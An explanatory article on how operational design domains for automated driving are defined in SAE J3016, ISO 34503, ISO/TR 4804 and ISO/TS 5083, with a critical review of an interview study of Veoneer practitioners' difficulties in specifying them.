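# Standard definitions of operating conditions for automated driving: ISO/TR 4804, ISO 34503 and related work

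## What are an operational context and an operational design domain?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving in a car, lorry or shuttle while it is active. Developers build most of these systems for limited conditions, such as certain roads, a top speed or daylight. Those conditions make up the system's operational design domain (ODD). A developer's safety claims hold only inside the ODD, so vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and the authorities that approve vehicles for public roads need to know where it ends. Standards bodies and industry groups have published a fair number of documents on how to describe an ODD. Their vocabulary overlaps with older software engineering terms, such as "use case" and "context", and even specialists confuse them.

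Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering association sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. At these levels the system performs the whole "dynamic driving task". In *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the same text, that task covers steering, speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not the choice of destination. The levels differ in what happens when the system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. A level 3 system asks a person to take over and normally keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A level 4 system needs nobody: it brings the vehicle to a stable stop by itself, for example on the hard shoulder. A level 5 system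 does the same and has no ODD limits, so it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could. (It may still have to wait out a white-out snowstorm.)

The level alone is a poor guide to how capable a system is. Enclosed airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore says that an accurate description needs both the level and the ODD, and calls the pair a "usage specification".

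### The SAE definition and its gaps

SAE defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The first version of J3016, from 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead. SAE dropped that term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

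A feature has exactly one ODD, which may include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits. A brief change in conditions does not always count as leaving the ODD. SAE gives the example of a level 3 motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its map and the vehicle ahead to continue, but if they fade for longer, it asks the person to take over.

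SAE J3016 does not fix which attributes a developer must list in an ODD. It mentions road types, weather, lighting, lane markings, roadside barriers and median strips, and ends the list with "etc." Nor does it prescribe a way of writing the conditions down, with units, thresholds or a rule for whatever the developer leaves out. The definition therefore accepts both precise and vague ODDs. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a feature that operates "under fair weather conditions", which nobody could check without asking what "fair" means.

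SAE left these things out on purpose. The committee reasoned that the range of possible ODDs is so wide that J3016 should describe the roles of system and user in more detail than ODD attributes. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told SAE International (2021) that it was keeping J3016 at a "high 'Constitution' level" and letting other SAE task forces write more detailed definitions consistent with it. SAE also states that J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements.

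The manufacturer sets the ODD, and its reasons need not be technical. SAE notes that revenue potential and risk management may also shape the choice. An ODD therefore describes the conditions a company has designed for, which may differ from the system's physical limits. Outsiders cannot simply work out the ODD from the car's sensors, which makes the lack of a set format a bigger problem for them.

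*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the SAE definition "leaves much room for interpretation", both about what belongs in an ODD and about how to argue that an ODD is complete.

### Use case, context, ODD and scenario

Most engineers would call the sentence "the system drives on motorways in good weather" a use case, a short description of what a system does in a given situation. A use case assumes certain surroundings, and the detailed requirements that engineers derive from it are valid only in those surroundings. For example, a rule for how far ahead a camera must recognise a stationary car may be sensible on a straight, dry road but meaningless in fog.

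The operational context is the system's surroundings. The usual definition of context in computing comes from Anind Dey's *Understanding and Using Context* (2001), which counts as context any information that helps to "characterise the situation of an entity". Entities are the people, places and objects that matter when somebody uses an application, and both the user and the application count as entities too. Dey's example is a handheld guide for visitors to an indoor site. The weather is not part of its context because the visitor is inside, but the other people in the visitor's party are, because they may affect which exhibits are of interest. What counts as context therefore depends on the application. For example, rain matters to a car on a motorway but hardly at all to a shuttle in an underground car park.

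Dey wrote the definition to replace earlier ones that listed examples, such as location, nearby people and nearby objects, arguing that a list gives no help with anything not on it. The SAE definition of the ODD has a similar problem. Its general test is whether the developer designed for the condition, but an outsider cannot apply that test, and the list of examples does not decide new cases. For example, the definition leaves open whether mobile network coverage or sensor cleanliness is an ODD condition.

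How the ODD relates to the context is less settled. Heyn and colleagues, who interviewed people in the industry, suggest that the ODD is an abstraction of the context. Nobody can list everything in the context of motorway driving, which includes low sun, spray from lorries, a mattress in the middle lane and a police officer waving traffic through. The ODD is the part of the context that a developer has defined precisely enough to test, and within which the developer is willing to guarantee safety and performance. On this view, whether a requirement is valid still depends on the context. If the use is narrow enough, as with a shuttle on a fenced track, the ODD can cover the whole context.

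A context definition is a written statement of the context for which a set of requirements should hold. The term is broader than "ODD definition", and a company may well have one without the other.

A scenario adds time and behaviour. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), treats a test scenario as a sequence of scenes involving the vehicle under test, other actors and the surrounding conditions. "Motorway, dry, daylight" is part of an ODD, while "a van cuts in from the right and brakes hard" is the core of a scenario that could take place on that motorway or on a city street. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the standard for specifying ODDs, describes how testers build a scenario by taking conditions from the ODD and adding a desired behaviour for the automated vehicle and a description of what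 the other road users do. They can also use the ODD to sort existing scenarios into those inside it, outside it and on its boundary. ISO wants tests outside the ODD as well, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system in situations for which it was not built.

An ODD therefore does not specify how the system will behave. Two cars with identical ODDs can respond quite differently to the van. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats this as a gap that matters for certification and offers a separate list of 21 behaviours to use alongside the ODD.

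### Operational domain, target operational domain and current operational domain

ISO 34503 has definitions for three more terms, all built on SAE's wording about environment, geography, time of day, traffic and roads:

- An operational domain (OD) is any set of operating conditions. It can describe a real place or synthetic conditions for testing, and no particular system need come into it.
- A target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in which an ADS will be expected to operate. It belongs to the place of deployment.
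- A current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions in the immediate vicinity of the vehicle at present.

Suppose a company wants to run automated lorries on one particular motorway. The target operational domain (TOD) covers all the conditions found on that motorway over the year, including two tunnels and fog in November. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions the developer designed the lorries for, perhaps everything except fog. The current operational domain (COD) covers the conditions a lorry faces at this moment, which might be dusk, a dry surface and dense traffic. If fog forms, the lorry has left its ODD but is still within its TOD.

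ISO's account of how the ODD and TOD relate is rather confusing. It first says that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, meaning that the place contains conditions beyond those in the design. It then expects the ODD of any ADS operating in a TOD to be a superset of the TOD. The two statements are consistent only if the first describes what tends to happen and the second is a requirement for deployment there. ISO ends by allowing either relation, but calls for measures to reduce the risk when the TOD is larger than the ODD. It also wants an objective boundary between the two, and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. In practice, neither need contain the other. For example, they only overlap when a lorry designed for snow but not for tunnels drives a route with tunnels and no snow.

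The meaning of OD widened late in the drafting. In ISO's July 2022 draft, an OD consisted of the real-world conditions that an ADS may experience. The version published in August 2023 also includes artificial test conditions, so OD can have a narrower meaning in papers written before then.

### The kinds of document

The documents that cover these terms differ considerably in status. Even within ISO, there are several types of document, and ISO/TC 204, the committee for intelligent transport systems, states how often it reviews them.

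| Kind of document | Who issues it | Standing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | ISO | Sets requirements on a stable subject; review every five years | ISO 34503:2023 |
| Technical specification (TS) | ISO | Sets requirements on a subject still in development; review every three years | ISO/TS 5083:2025 |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | ISO, sometimes with a partner | Meets an urgent need quickly; lasts six years at most | ISO/SAE PAS 22736:2021 |
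| Technical report (TR) | ISO | Informs only, with no requirements | ISO/TR 4804:2020 |
| Recommended practice | SAE International | Voluntary | J3016 |
| Consortium standard or best practice | An industry group | Voluntary, agreed among members and interested companies | ASAM OpenODD |
| Regulation | A government or an international body | Legally binding | National vehicle approval rules |

A "requirement" in an ISO document is a condition that a company must meet to claim conformity. The document does not oblige the company to make that claim, but a contract or a law that refers to the standard can. Unlike the document types above it, a technical report contains no requirements, so a company can learn from it but cannot claim conformity to it. The abbreviation PAS can be ambiguous because the British Standards Institution also uses it for its own documents.

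The most widely used definitions are in SAE International's J3016, which is a recommended practice, one of the weaker forms of standard. ISO's edition, PAS 22736, is technically equivalent, and its foreword quotes SAE's rules, which make use of the document "entirely voluntary". The PAS was published in August 2021, so it reaches ISO's six-year limit in August 2027. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in August 2023 to turn it into a technical specification, but in July 2026 ISO was still selling the first edition for 181 Swiss francs, although SAE provides the same text for free.

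Industry groups work faster than ISO. For example, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published its *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* in 2020, three years before ISO 34503, arguing that manufacturers, developers and transport authorities needed common terms to work together.

Regulators need a definition that will hold up in law, and so far they have kept it short. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a record of drafting work at the United Nations, defines the ODD as the "conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate", which is SAE's definition without the examples.

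### The motorway sentence, read by two companies

Suppose a manufacturer sends the supplier of its camera software the description "the system drives on motorways in good weather", and neither side asks any questions.

The manufacturer and the supplier may disagree about what the motorway includes. The manufacturer means everything between joining and leaving it, including slip roads, toll plazas and roadworks, while the supplier means the through lanes between junctions, with freshly painted markings. J3016 would not help them much. One of its examples restricts a feature to "fully access-controlled freeways" and separately requires good lane markings and no construction, which suggests that the road type alone does not exclude roadworks. But a supplier that has never seen the example has no reason to read the term that way.

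"Good weather" is even less precise. The manufacturer may take it to mean anything short of a storm, and the supplier may take it to mean a dry road. They could then disagree about drizzle, or about a road that is still wet an hour after the rain has stopped. Low sun in a clear sky also fits the description but is very bad for a camera. Heyn and colleagues cite the phrase as a case where engineers lack the terms to compare one description with another. Even if the two companies agreed on a rainfall limit, they would still have to decide how long it must rain before the vehicle has left its ODD.

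The sentence also leaves out conditions such as night, traffic jams and speed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for handling such omissions in OpenODD, the ODD language from the industry association ASAM. The restrictive mode excludes anything not specified, and the permissive mode includes it. If the manufacturer reads the sentence permissively, the cameras have to work at night, in a jam and at any speed the car can reach. A supplier who reads it restrictively can exclude night driving, but strictly that reading also excludes daytime driving, because the sentence doesn't mention daylight either, so the system may not drive at all.

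## What goes wrong when each company defines the operating conditions in its own way?

The disagreement over the motorway sentence is an invented example, but people who build these systems describe very similar disagreements. The most detailed account comes from Heyn and colleagues, who studied Veoneer, a maker of driver assistance and automated driving products. Veoneer is a Tier 1 supplier, meaning it develops systems and sells them directly to vehicle manufacturers. Two members of the team, Linder and Subbiah, had already written up the same interviews at greater length in their master's thesis, *Deriving Contextual Definition and Requirements from Use Cases of Autonomous Drive* (2021), which includes vote counts missing from the later paper.

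### Thirteen interviews and a focus group

The team interviewed 13 people by video call, for about an hour each. Seven worked for Tier 1 suppliers, four for three manufacturers (one each in Sweden, China and Japan), one for a Japanese automotive research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. The team chose people in different positions, including system engineers, product owners and function developers, who build a feature from its specification. They asked what "context" and "ODD" meant, how the interviewee's company gets from a use case to an ODD, what goes wrong along the way and what would help.

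The researchers then labelled the statements in the transcripts, sorted the labels into categories and looked for patterns, or "themes". A second group of three researchers checked the themes. Four of the interviewees then met online as a focus group and voted on whether they recognised each problem and whether each proposed remedy would help. Heyn and colleagues say that they published only the themes that won a simple majority.

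### What the interviewees meant by an ODD

None of the 13 interviewees was entirely sure what a "context definition" is in automated driving. Two thought that context and operational design domain (ODD) were the same thing, while most saw the ODD as a way of representing the context. They were more familiar with the ODD. All of them accepted SAE's definition of it, although the interviewers had shown it to them first, and all said that there is no standard format for writing an ODD.

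A majority also found the SAE definition incomplete. They wanted an ODD to cover the state of the vehicle, such as what its sensors can do, and the behaviour of the driver, including whether the driver is drunk. Ten practitioners wanted it to state road and lane conditions explicitly. SAE's definition already mentions "roadway characteristics", and Linder and Subbiah reply that this covers road conditions. The ten probably asked anyway because nothing in the definition requires anyone to write the road conditions down. A fixed list of attributes might solve that problem, but a longer definition would not.

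It was also unclear who was responsible for deriving the ODD. When Linder and Subbiah asked, the answers included system engineers, safety engineers, enterprise architects, the manufacturer, the supplier and a standards body.

### From use case to ODD, or the other way round

Interviewee F, a function developer who also works on functional safety, starts with the use case. F's team looks for the situations in which the use case would happen, then analyses the environment and the vehicle's internal condition in those situations. The results make up the ODD.

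Interviewee K, a specialist in sensors for features such as blind spot detection, works on a team that first writes an initial ODD, then derives use cases and requirements from it and keeps only the most relevant use cases. As the team learns what the system can do, it widens the ODD and adds use cases, adjusting the ODD and the use cases until they match.

For a motorway feature, F would start from what a motorway trip involves and might include tunnels, spray and slip roads in the ODD. K might start with a dry motorway in daylight, which its sensors can handle, and add rain after testing. Both would call the result an ODD, but F's would list what the system needs to handle and K's what it can handle so far. A manufacturer that works like F could mistake a supplier's early ODD for a refusal to do the job. A supplier that works like K could assume that somebody has already shown the manufacturer's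 ODD to be feasible.

Interviewee D's company works down from the use case and up from the sensor's specification, but it never properly connects the two, and nobody writes a description of the context. Interviewee H derives the context from the ODD, which reverses F's order.

Neither order is simply wrong. Interviewee I gave the example of a system that detects ice poorly in simulation. Instead of relying on the sensors, the developer can make the ODD depend on the weather record, because there is probably ice if it rained yesterday and the temperature is below zero. Studying the use case alone would not reveal this condition. Heyn and colleagues argue that with machine learning the desired behaviour and the context are so intertwined that it is unclear which to define first. Problems arise when two companies use different orders without knowing it.

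### How the obstacles affect a supplier that trains perception software

Perception software recognises cars, people and lane lines in sensor data. Suppliers build much of it with machine learning. They collect images, people label the objects in them, and the software learns to reproduce the labels. It tends to work well on images like those it learned from and less predictably on others. Heyn and colleagues note that the choice of data therefore limits the software to a certain context, often without anyone stating that limit. By deciding which roads to film and on which days, an engineer in effect defines part of the ODD.

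Most of the interviewees' complaints are about things that this engineer would have to guess. These are the focus group's votes on those complaints, from Linder and Subbiah's thesis. Only three people took part in some of the votes.

| Obstacle | Focus group members who recognised it |
|---|---|
| No standard way of defining an ODD | 4 of 4 |
| No way to show that an ODD is complete | 4 of 4 |
| Some conditions are hard to describe | 4 of 4 |
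| No common process | 4 of 4 |
| Different people read the same requirement differently | 4 of 4 |
| Nobody documents the assumptions | 3 of 4 |
| Function developers have too little say | 2 of 4 |
| ODDs are overcautious | 2 of 4 |
| Feedback between stages is missing | 1 of 3 |
| The process is "blurry and unsharp" | 0 of 3 |

Terms without numbers, such as "good weather", cause problems when the supplier collects data. If the supplier in the motorway example films only dry roads, the software never learns what headlights reflected by a wet road look like. The supplier chooses its test images using the same idea of good weather, so the software passes every test and then fails on wet roads in the manufacturer's car.

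Numerical limits solve only part of this, because a car may not be able to tell when it has crossed them. One example from the interviews was a limit of 25 millimetres of rain an hour in a car that has no input on rainfall. All four members of the focus group recognised this problem. Combinations of conditions are harder still. A car may be able to detect low sun or ice but not both, and nobody may know how the two together affect the camera.

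The lack of a common language hurts suppliers with several customers most. Interviewees said that manufacturers, and even teams within one manufacturer, define ODDs in different ways. Companies write a specification for requirements but have no equivalent document for context, so a supplier can receive a requirement without the conditions in which it should hold. The supplier cannot easily tell whether images collected for one customer will suit another, so it has to collect new images or risk using unsuitable ones. One interviewee said that manufacturers treat their use cases as their property, which prevents the supplier from reusing them, but only one member of the focus group saw this as an obstacle.

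The interviewee from the Swedish Transport Administration also said that the form of an ODD depends on the manufacturer, for example on whether it runs a control tower for its vehicles. The administration does not deal with ODDs, but it talks to manufacturers about roads, such as whether to alter a roundabout on a 10-kilometre route from a factory to a harbour. The interviewee said such changes last for a hundred years, so the administration is reluctant to make them for ordinary production cars based on assumptions.

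Nobody had a method or template for showing that an ODD includes everything that matters. A list of conditions does not show what is missing from it, and the most likely omissions are combinations such as low sun with snow on the road. There is therefore no agreed point at which the supplier has collected enough data. This also affects the manufacturer, whose safety argument relies on the supplier's software. One member of the focus group pointed out that missing a single use case can leave a company with a much wider ODD.

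Undocumented assumptions are dangerous because the next reader can mistake them for facts. Interviewees gave the example of motorways, where developers assume there are no pedestrians or cyclists because the law forbids them, but said the car must still be able to brake for one. If the supplier films motorways without pedestrians and never records why, the manufacturer has no reason to ask, and the software will have been trained on hardly any examples of a driver getting out of a broken-down car on a motorway. Another common assumption is that things move linearly, for example that a cyclist will carry on in the same direction at the same speed.

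Function developers often have no part in defining the context, and the person who writes a requirement often has no direct contact with the person who implements it. In a perception team, the developers are the people most likely to know that low sun ruins the camera image. If they see only the finished requirement, nobody raises the problem until late in the project. The evidence is mixed. Developers complained in the interviews that they could not see the reasons behind requirements, but all four members of the focus group denied that a lack of transparency was a problem. The group was split on whether developers have too little say, and Linder and Subbiah think the members' own positions may explain this.

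Overcautious ODDs follow from the other obstacles. Developers who do not know the real context start with very narrow conditions and widen them only after proving that each small extension is safe. The supplier has to collect data and test again for every extension, and in the meantime the manufacturer has a system that does not operate in conditions it could have handled. This seems the least worrying of these obstacles, because if no one can show that an ODD is complete, it is better to make it too narrow than too broad. Linder and Subbiah accept that such caution may be necessary at an early stage.

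### The remedies the interviewees proposed

All the interviewees wanted a standard, both for describing the context and for the process that leads to an ODD. When the focus group ranked the proposals for improving the process, "structured and standardised approach" tied for first with giving function developers a bigger role, followed by continuous delivery of updated requirements.

The other ideas were more specific:

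- One interviewee wanted explicit criteria for deciding when an ODD is complete. All four members of the focus group agreed.
- Another proposal was a tool that takes the context, the requirements and the test cases and suggests a suitable ODD. All four liked this too, but Linder and Subbiah expect it to be difficult to build.
- Engineers could use their hazard analysis, which estimates how often a vehicle will be exposed to a dangerous situation, to decide what the ODD should include. Three of the four agreed.
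- More varied sensor data would help engineers to see which conditions occur in practice.
- Companies could make better use of what they learn in harbours and on factory sites when they move to public roads.
- Requirements work should fit better into SAFe, a framework for agile development in large organisations. (The thesis has this as "this new safe setup", a small misreading of the kind that the interviewees complained about.)

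The focus group unanimously rejected a proposal to define the "non-operative domain", the conditions in which the system will not work. This is surprising because most of the 13 interviewees had wanted a description of the zone just outside the ODD, where the system performs worse but is still safe. One interviewee said companies avoid the subject partly because of liability.

A list of agreed attributes would meet only some of these requests. It would give companies a shared vocabulary, and it would help with completeness to the extent that people can check their ODD against it. It would not settle whether to start from the use case or the ODD, who is responsible, or whether developers are involved.

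### How far to trust the study

The interviews mostly reflect one company's view. Heyn and colleagues mention two supplier companies when describing the sample but later refer to one company with offices in Sweden and the United States, and Linder and Subbiah place all seven supplier employees at Veoneer. Veoneer also found most of the participants. A supplier can easily see that its customers all define operating conditions differently, but it is less able to explain why.

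The focus group adds little independent support, since its four members were checking a summary of what they and nine others had said. The votes also fit badly with the rule that only majority themes went into the paper. Overcautious ODDs and the exclusion of developers each got two votes out of four, and missing feedback got one out of three, yet the paper lists all three. The "blurry" process got no votes, though the published theme combines it with the lack of a common process, which everyone recognised. The top five rows of the table are much better supported than the bottom five.

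The questions may have encouraged complaints. The interview guide includes questions about "issues" and "main concerns", and "a lack of process" as a prompt for anyone who struggles to describe theirs. It also includes a question about what works well. The whole focus group thought use cases were a good way to communicate, and two members thought the existing process was well established, although the group also called it inefficient. Nobody measured the harm, for example by counting delayed projects, repeated data collection or faults traced to a vague ODD, so the problems described above are plausible but not demonstrated.

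Other work supports the main complaints, but some of it is less independent than it looks. Heyn and colleagues cite Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, on the lack of standardisation, and Heyn is an author of both papers. The earlier paper is also a proposal rather than a survey of practice. It starts from the difficulty of arguing that a safety case is complete and uses the ODD to limit what the developer has to argue about. This works only if the vehicle never leaves its ODD, so Gyllenhammar and colleagues offer four strategies:

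1. Build the condition into the feature itself.
2. Accept only trips that the vehicle can finish inside the ODD.
3. Identify in advance the places and times at which a condition will change.
4. Measure conditions such as rain or road friction while driving.

Even so, everyone in the focus group agreed that the developer has to know which conditions belong in the ODD.

Better confirmation comes from outside the Swedish team. Linder and Subbiah summarise American work from 2018, which found that each manufacturer specifies ODDs in its own way and that even the boundaries between light, moderate and heavy snow are hard to define. They also cite Siddartha Khastgir, who wrote in 2020 that experts in industry, government and universities disagreed about what an ODD is, and that many people confused it with a scenario.

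In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), 19 practitioners from five companies described similar difficulties. They often rely on ODDs and scenarios because they struggle to specify requirements in advance, and they find it hard to describe rare cases and to write specifications for data and labels. They also reported trouble detecting whether a vehicle is inside its ODD or leaving it. None of the three people who voted on this in the Veoneer focus group recognised it as a problem. The larger study is probably the better guide here, although researchers from Chalmers and Gothenburg took part in both.

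The interviews took place by August 2021, two years before ISO 34503 and almost four years before OpenODD 1.0.0. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice was already available, and the British Standards Institution had published an ODD taxonomy, PAS 1883, in August 2020. One interviewee said that there were suggestions for how to derive requirements, but hardly anyone used them. So part of what the interviewees called a lack of standards may have been that few people used the guidance available, although Heyn and colleagues saw the standards themselves as unfinished and listed ISO/TR 4804 among those still pending.

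## What did ISO/TR 4804 say, and what replaced it?

ISO published ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, on 3 December 2020. It marked the report for revision on 11 May 2022 and published the replacement, ISO/TS 5083, in April 2025. Heyn and colleagues described ISO/TR 4804 as pending in 2022, but the document still in preparation then was ISO/TS 5083.

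The mistake hardly weakens the interviewees' complaint, because the report would not have given them the format they wanted. The report was a 111-page guide to making level 3 and level 4 systems safe and protecting them from hackers. It contained no taxonomy of operating conditions, and as a technical report it set no requirements that a supplier could hold a customer to. It also had no normative references, so readers did not have to apply any other standards alongside it.

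### The white paper behind the report

ISO/TR 4804 began as an industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), which described how to design and test a level 3 or level 4 system, starting from general safety principles and working down to sensors and software. Eleven companies published it on 2 July 2019. According to Infineon's press release of that day, they were Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, FCA US, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. They included car makers, parts suppliers, chip makers and a map company, but no public authority, although the paper's principles came mainly from publications by authorities and consumer groups.

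The companies did not want the white paper to bind them, and each reserved the right to use whatever standards suited it. But they intended to propose the next version for international standardisation. According to slides from December 2019, also titled *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), they applied to ISO for a technical report on 4 September 2019, two months after the white paper came out. They planned to publish the second version as that report in 2020.

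ISO credits only its own road vehicles committee in the foreword, but the report clearly resembles the white paper. The introductions open with the same sentence. Both documents have twelve principles, the same thirteen capabilities in the same order, four example systems and an annex on neural networks. ISO changed some names, such as "traffic jam pilot" to "traffic jam chauffeur system". It also dropped the white paper's heading on legal frameworks and added an annex listing proposed standards.

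ISO publishes the report's definitions and table of contents for free but sells the rest. The white paper is free, so it is the best public guide to the paid sections, though ISO may have changed the details.

### The ODD in the report's definitions

ISO took SAE's definition of the ODD and added a note that the limits "reflect the technological capability" of the system. SAE's J3016 also allows revenue and risk management to shape an ODD. If a developer's ODD excludes snow, a reader of the ISO note would conclude that the system cannot cope with snow, but a reader of J3016 would have to consider that the developer may not have wanted to pay for winter tests.

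The report also introduced the term "ODD functional adaptation" for the ability to "operate safely with reduced performance" when the system detects that it is falling short inside its ODD. ISO's examples are slowing down because of dense fog, poor sensor performance or low fuel.

Fog can therefore be inside the ODD of a vehicle that handles it badly. In the earlier lorry example, the developer left fog out of the ODD, so a lorry that met fog had to stop or hand over. With functional adaptation, the developer could include fog and have the lorry slow down. Both designs are reasonable, but a manufacturer that sees fog included in the ODD may expect normal speed, and the supplier can use the term without stating how fast the lorry will drive at each level of visibility.

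Under ISO's term, the ODD includes much the same zone that most of the Veoneer interviewees placed just outside it, so two companies could agree on how a vehicle behaves in fog and still write different ODDs for it.

### Four example systems

The white paper gave four examples of automated driving systems to show how its approach would work in practice. ISO kept all four but renamed them. The operating conditions below are from the white paper.

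| Example | Level | Where it drives | Top speed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam pilot | 3 | Structurally separated roads, typically with no pedestrians or cyclists | 60 km/h | Only behind another vehicle, in daylight, without rain and above freezing; no roadworks |
| Highway pilot | 3 | Structurally separated roads | 130 km/h | Day and night, moderate rain and snow, roadworks |
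| Urban pilot | 4 | Urban areas, as part of a fleet | 70 km/h | Large ODD with a safety driver, "very limited ODD" without one |
| Car park pilot | 4 | Certified parking structures or areas | 10 km/h | Mainly off-street parking and logistics areas |

The traffic jam pilot's ODD is close to checkable, because nearly every condition is yes-or-no or has a number. The highway pilot's ODD is less clear. It resolves the question of roadworks from the motorway example, but the supplier would still have to guess what "moderate" rain means. The urban pilot entry gives almost nothing beyond the speed limit. It also implies two ODDs for one system, depending on who is on board, whereas SAE allows only one per feature.

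The vagueness was partly deliberate. Wood and colleagues wrote that there were several possible ways to define a system and its ODD, and that they did not intend to set a minimum or maximum standard. They included the examples to illustrate system architecture, not as model ODDs. Still, the 157-page safety document, written by eleven large companies, lacked a common way to describe rain.

### What depends on the ODD

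The white paper's safety target depends on the ODD, because the companies wanted their vehicles to be better than the average human driver "within the same ODD" at avoiding serious hazards such as collisions. Wood and colleagues cite an average of 228 million kilometres between fatal crashes in the United States and 661 million on German motorways. A motorway system in Germany would have to beat the second figure, which is almost three times the first. A system that drives only on dry days should presumably be compared with human drivers on dry days. If the ODD is vague, nobody can tell which human drivers to compare the system with.

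Testing also depends on the ODD. Wood and colleagues ask for perception tests on data that describe what the sensors will encounter within the ODD in "sufficiently exhaustive" detail, and that are separate from the data used in development. The separation is easy to verify, but exhaustiveness raises the completeness problem from the Veoneer study.

ISO calls one of the twelve principles "operational design domain handling". Under the white paper's version, when the system recognises a limit on its safe operation, it must compensate or ask the driver in good time to take over. It must also account for the situations that typically occur in its ODD and deal with the risks they pose.

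To meet the principles, a system needs the thirteen capabilities. Seven are "fail-safe", meaning that the system can stop providing them because their loss is harmless or something else covers for it. The other six are "fail-degraded" and have to keep working to some extent after a failure, until the vehicle is safe. Several of them require the vehicle to know where its ODD ends:

- **Determine location (FS_1).** The vehicle works out whether it is inside an ODD that depends on place and may predict when it is about to leave. The system must know this before anyone can switch it on, which prevents misuse outside the ODD.
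- **Determine if specified nominal performance is not achieved (FS_7).** Monitors detect when some part of the system is performing worse than specified, for example because of the weather.
- **Ensure safe mode transitions and awareness (FD_3).** The automated mode can start only inside the ODD and must end before the vehicle leaves it.
- **Perform degraded mode within reduced system constraints (FD_6).** The vehicle drives on with new limits, possibly for a short time only. ISO renamed this one after its new term, so it became "Perform ODD functional adaptation within reduced system constraints".

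### Finding the edge of the ODD on a map

Wood and colleagues explain how a vehicle can recognise an ODD limit that depends on location. Satellite positioning alone isn't enough, because bridges and tunnels block the signal. The developer therefore picks a set of landmarks from a detailed map, such as guardrails, traffic signs and light poles. The vehicle's sensors must be able to detect these landmarks reliably, they should rarely change, and somebody must be able to check quickly that the map is up to date. Together with the sensor data, the landmarks must be enough to show that the vehicle is reaching the limit.

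The method fails when the road no longer matches the map. A dented guardrail causes no problem, but if a severe crash has removed a long stretch of it, the vehicle may misjudge its position. Roadworks are easier to deal with because they are planned. Wood and colleagues, whose industry group included no road authority, want road authorities to make their construction and maintenance plans fully transparent and easily accessible to every map provider.

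A map can show where a tunnel starts, but for weather the vehicle has to rely on its sensors and on monitors that detect poor performance. A monitor may register that the camera image has become worse without measuring the rain. That could be enough to slow the car down sensibly, but not to enforce a written limit of 25 millimetres of rain an hour, the example that came up at Veoneer.

### ISO/TS 5083 and its requirements

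ISO withdrew the report on 29 April 2025. Its replacement is *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025), which has 158 pages and costs 227 Swiss francs. It is a technical specification, so companies can claim conformity with it, which they could not do with the report. Each main topic has objectives, then "requirements and recommendations", usually followed by optional "example solutions". ISO also rewrote the scope, which now expressly includes lorries and buses.

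In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, David Ward calls ISO/TS 5083 "the first international engineering standard" for the safety of automated driving systems. His company, HORIBA MIRA, led the British delegation and sells training courses on the document. His claim has some merit because the older safety standards originally assumed a human driver, but a technical specification ranks below a full International Standard.

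It also exempts systems "or related elements" that were already in operation or under development before publication. This covers every automated vehicle on the road in April 2025 and presumably many that will reach the market over the following years. Because of the words "related elements", a supplier could argue, for example, that camera software it began in 2023 is still exempt when a manufacturer puts it into a new car, although the manufacturer may well disagree.

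### What changed for the ODD

ISO kept the SAE definition but dropped the note about technological capability. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated omits the note, and the published definition begins with the same words. "ODD functional adaptation" is no longer a defined term either. The idea may have survived, since one example is a design that adapts driving decisions to changes in what the system can do.

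The definition of "minimal risk condition", which matters at the edge of the ODD, also changed. In the 2019 white paper, it could be a standstill, a takeover by the driver or continued driving with reduced capabilities. In ISO/TS 5083, it is a "stable, stopped condition". A car that slows down for fog but keeps driving might meet the white paper's definition, but it does not meet the one in ISO/TS 5083.

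The clause closest to the interviewees' complaints is 6.1, "Defining the ADS feature". ISO defines a feature as what a system does at a given level of automation within a particular ODD, if it has one, so describing a feature properly involves its ODD. Clause 6.1 comes before the clauses on risk criteria and safety requirements, which fits the view that a requirement means little until someone has fixed the conditions. But the whole clause, including its example, is about two pages long, too short to include a list of attributes or a format. ISO 34503 covers those.

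ISO lists no normative references in the new document, ISO/TS 5083, so a company can conform to it without using ISO 34503. The annex of related standards or the bibliography, which are only in the paid text, may well mention ISO 34503. Such a mention would be for information only and would not oblige anyone to write an ODD in that form.

### Assumptions outside the system

The most promising addition for a supplier is probably the treatment of assumptions. In the foreword, ISO mentions new clarifications on assumptions and requirements "allocated externally to the ADS", meaning that someone or something other than the automated driving system has to fulfil them. Clause 7.2 covers these in about eight pages, four times the length of the clause on defining the feature. The examples include training for users, instructions for firefighters and other first responders, and the organisation of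 a robotaxi service. Clause 7.4 covers verifying and confirming the external aspects.

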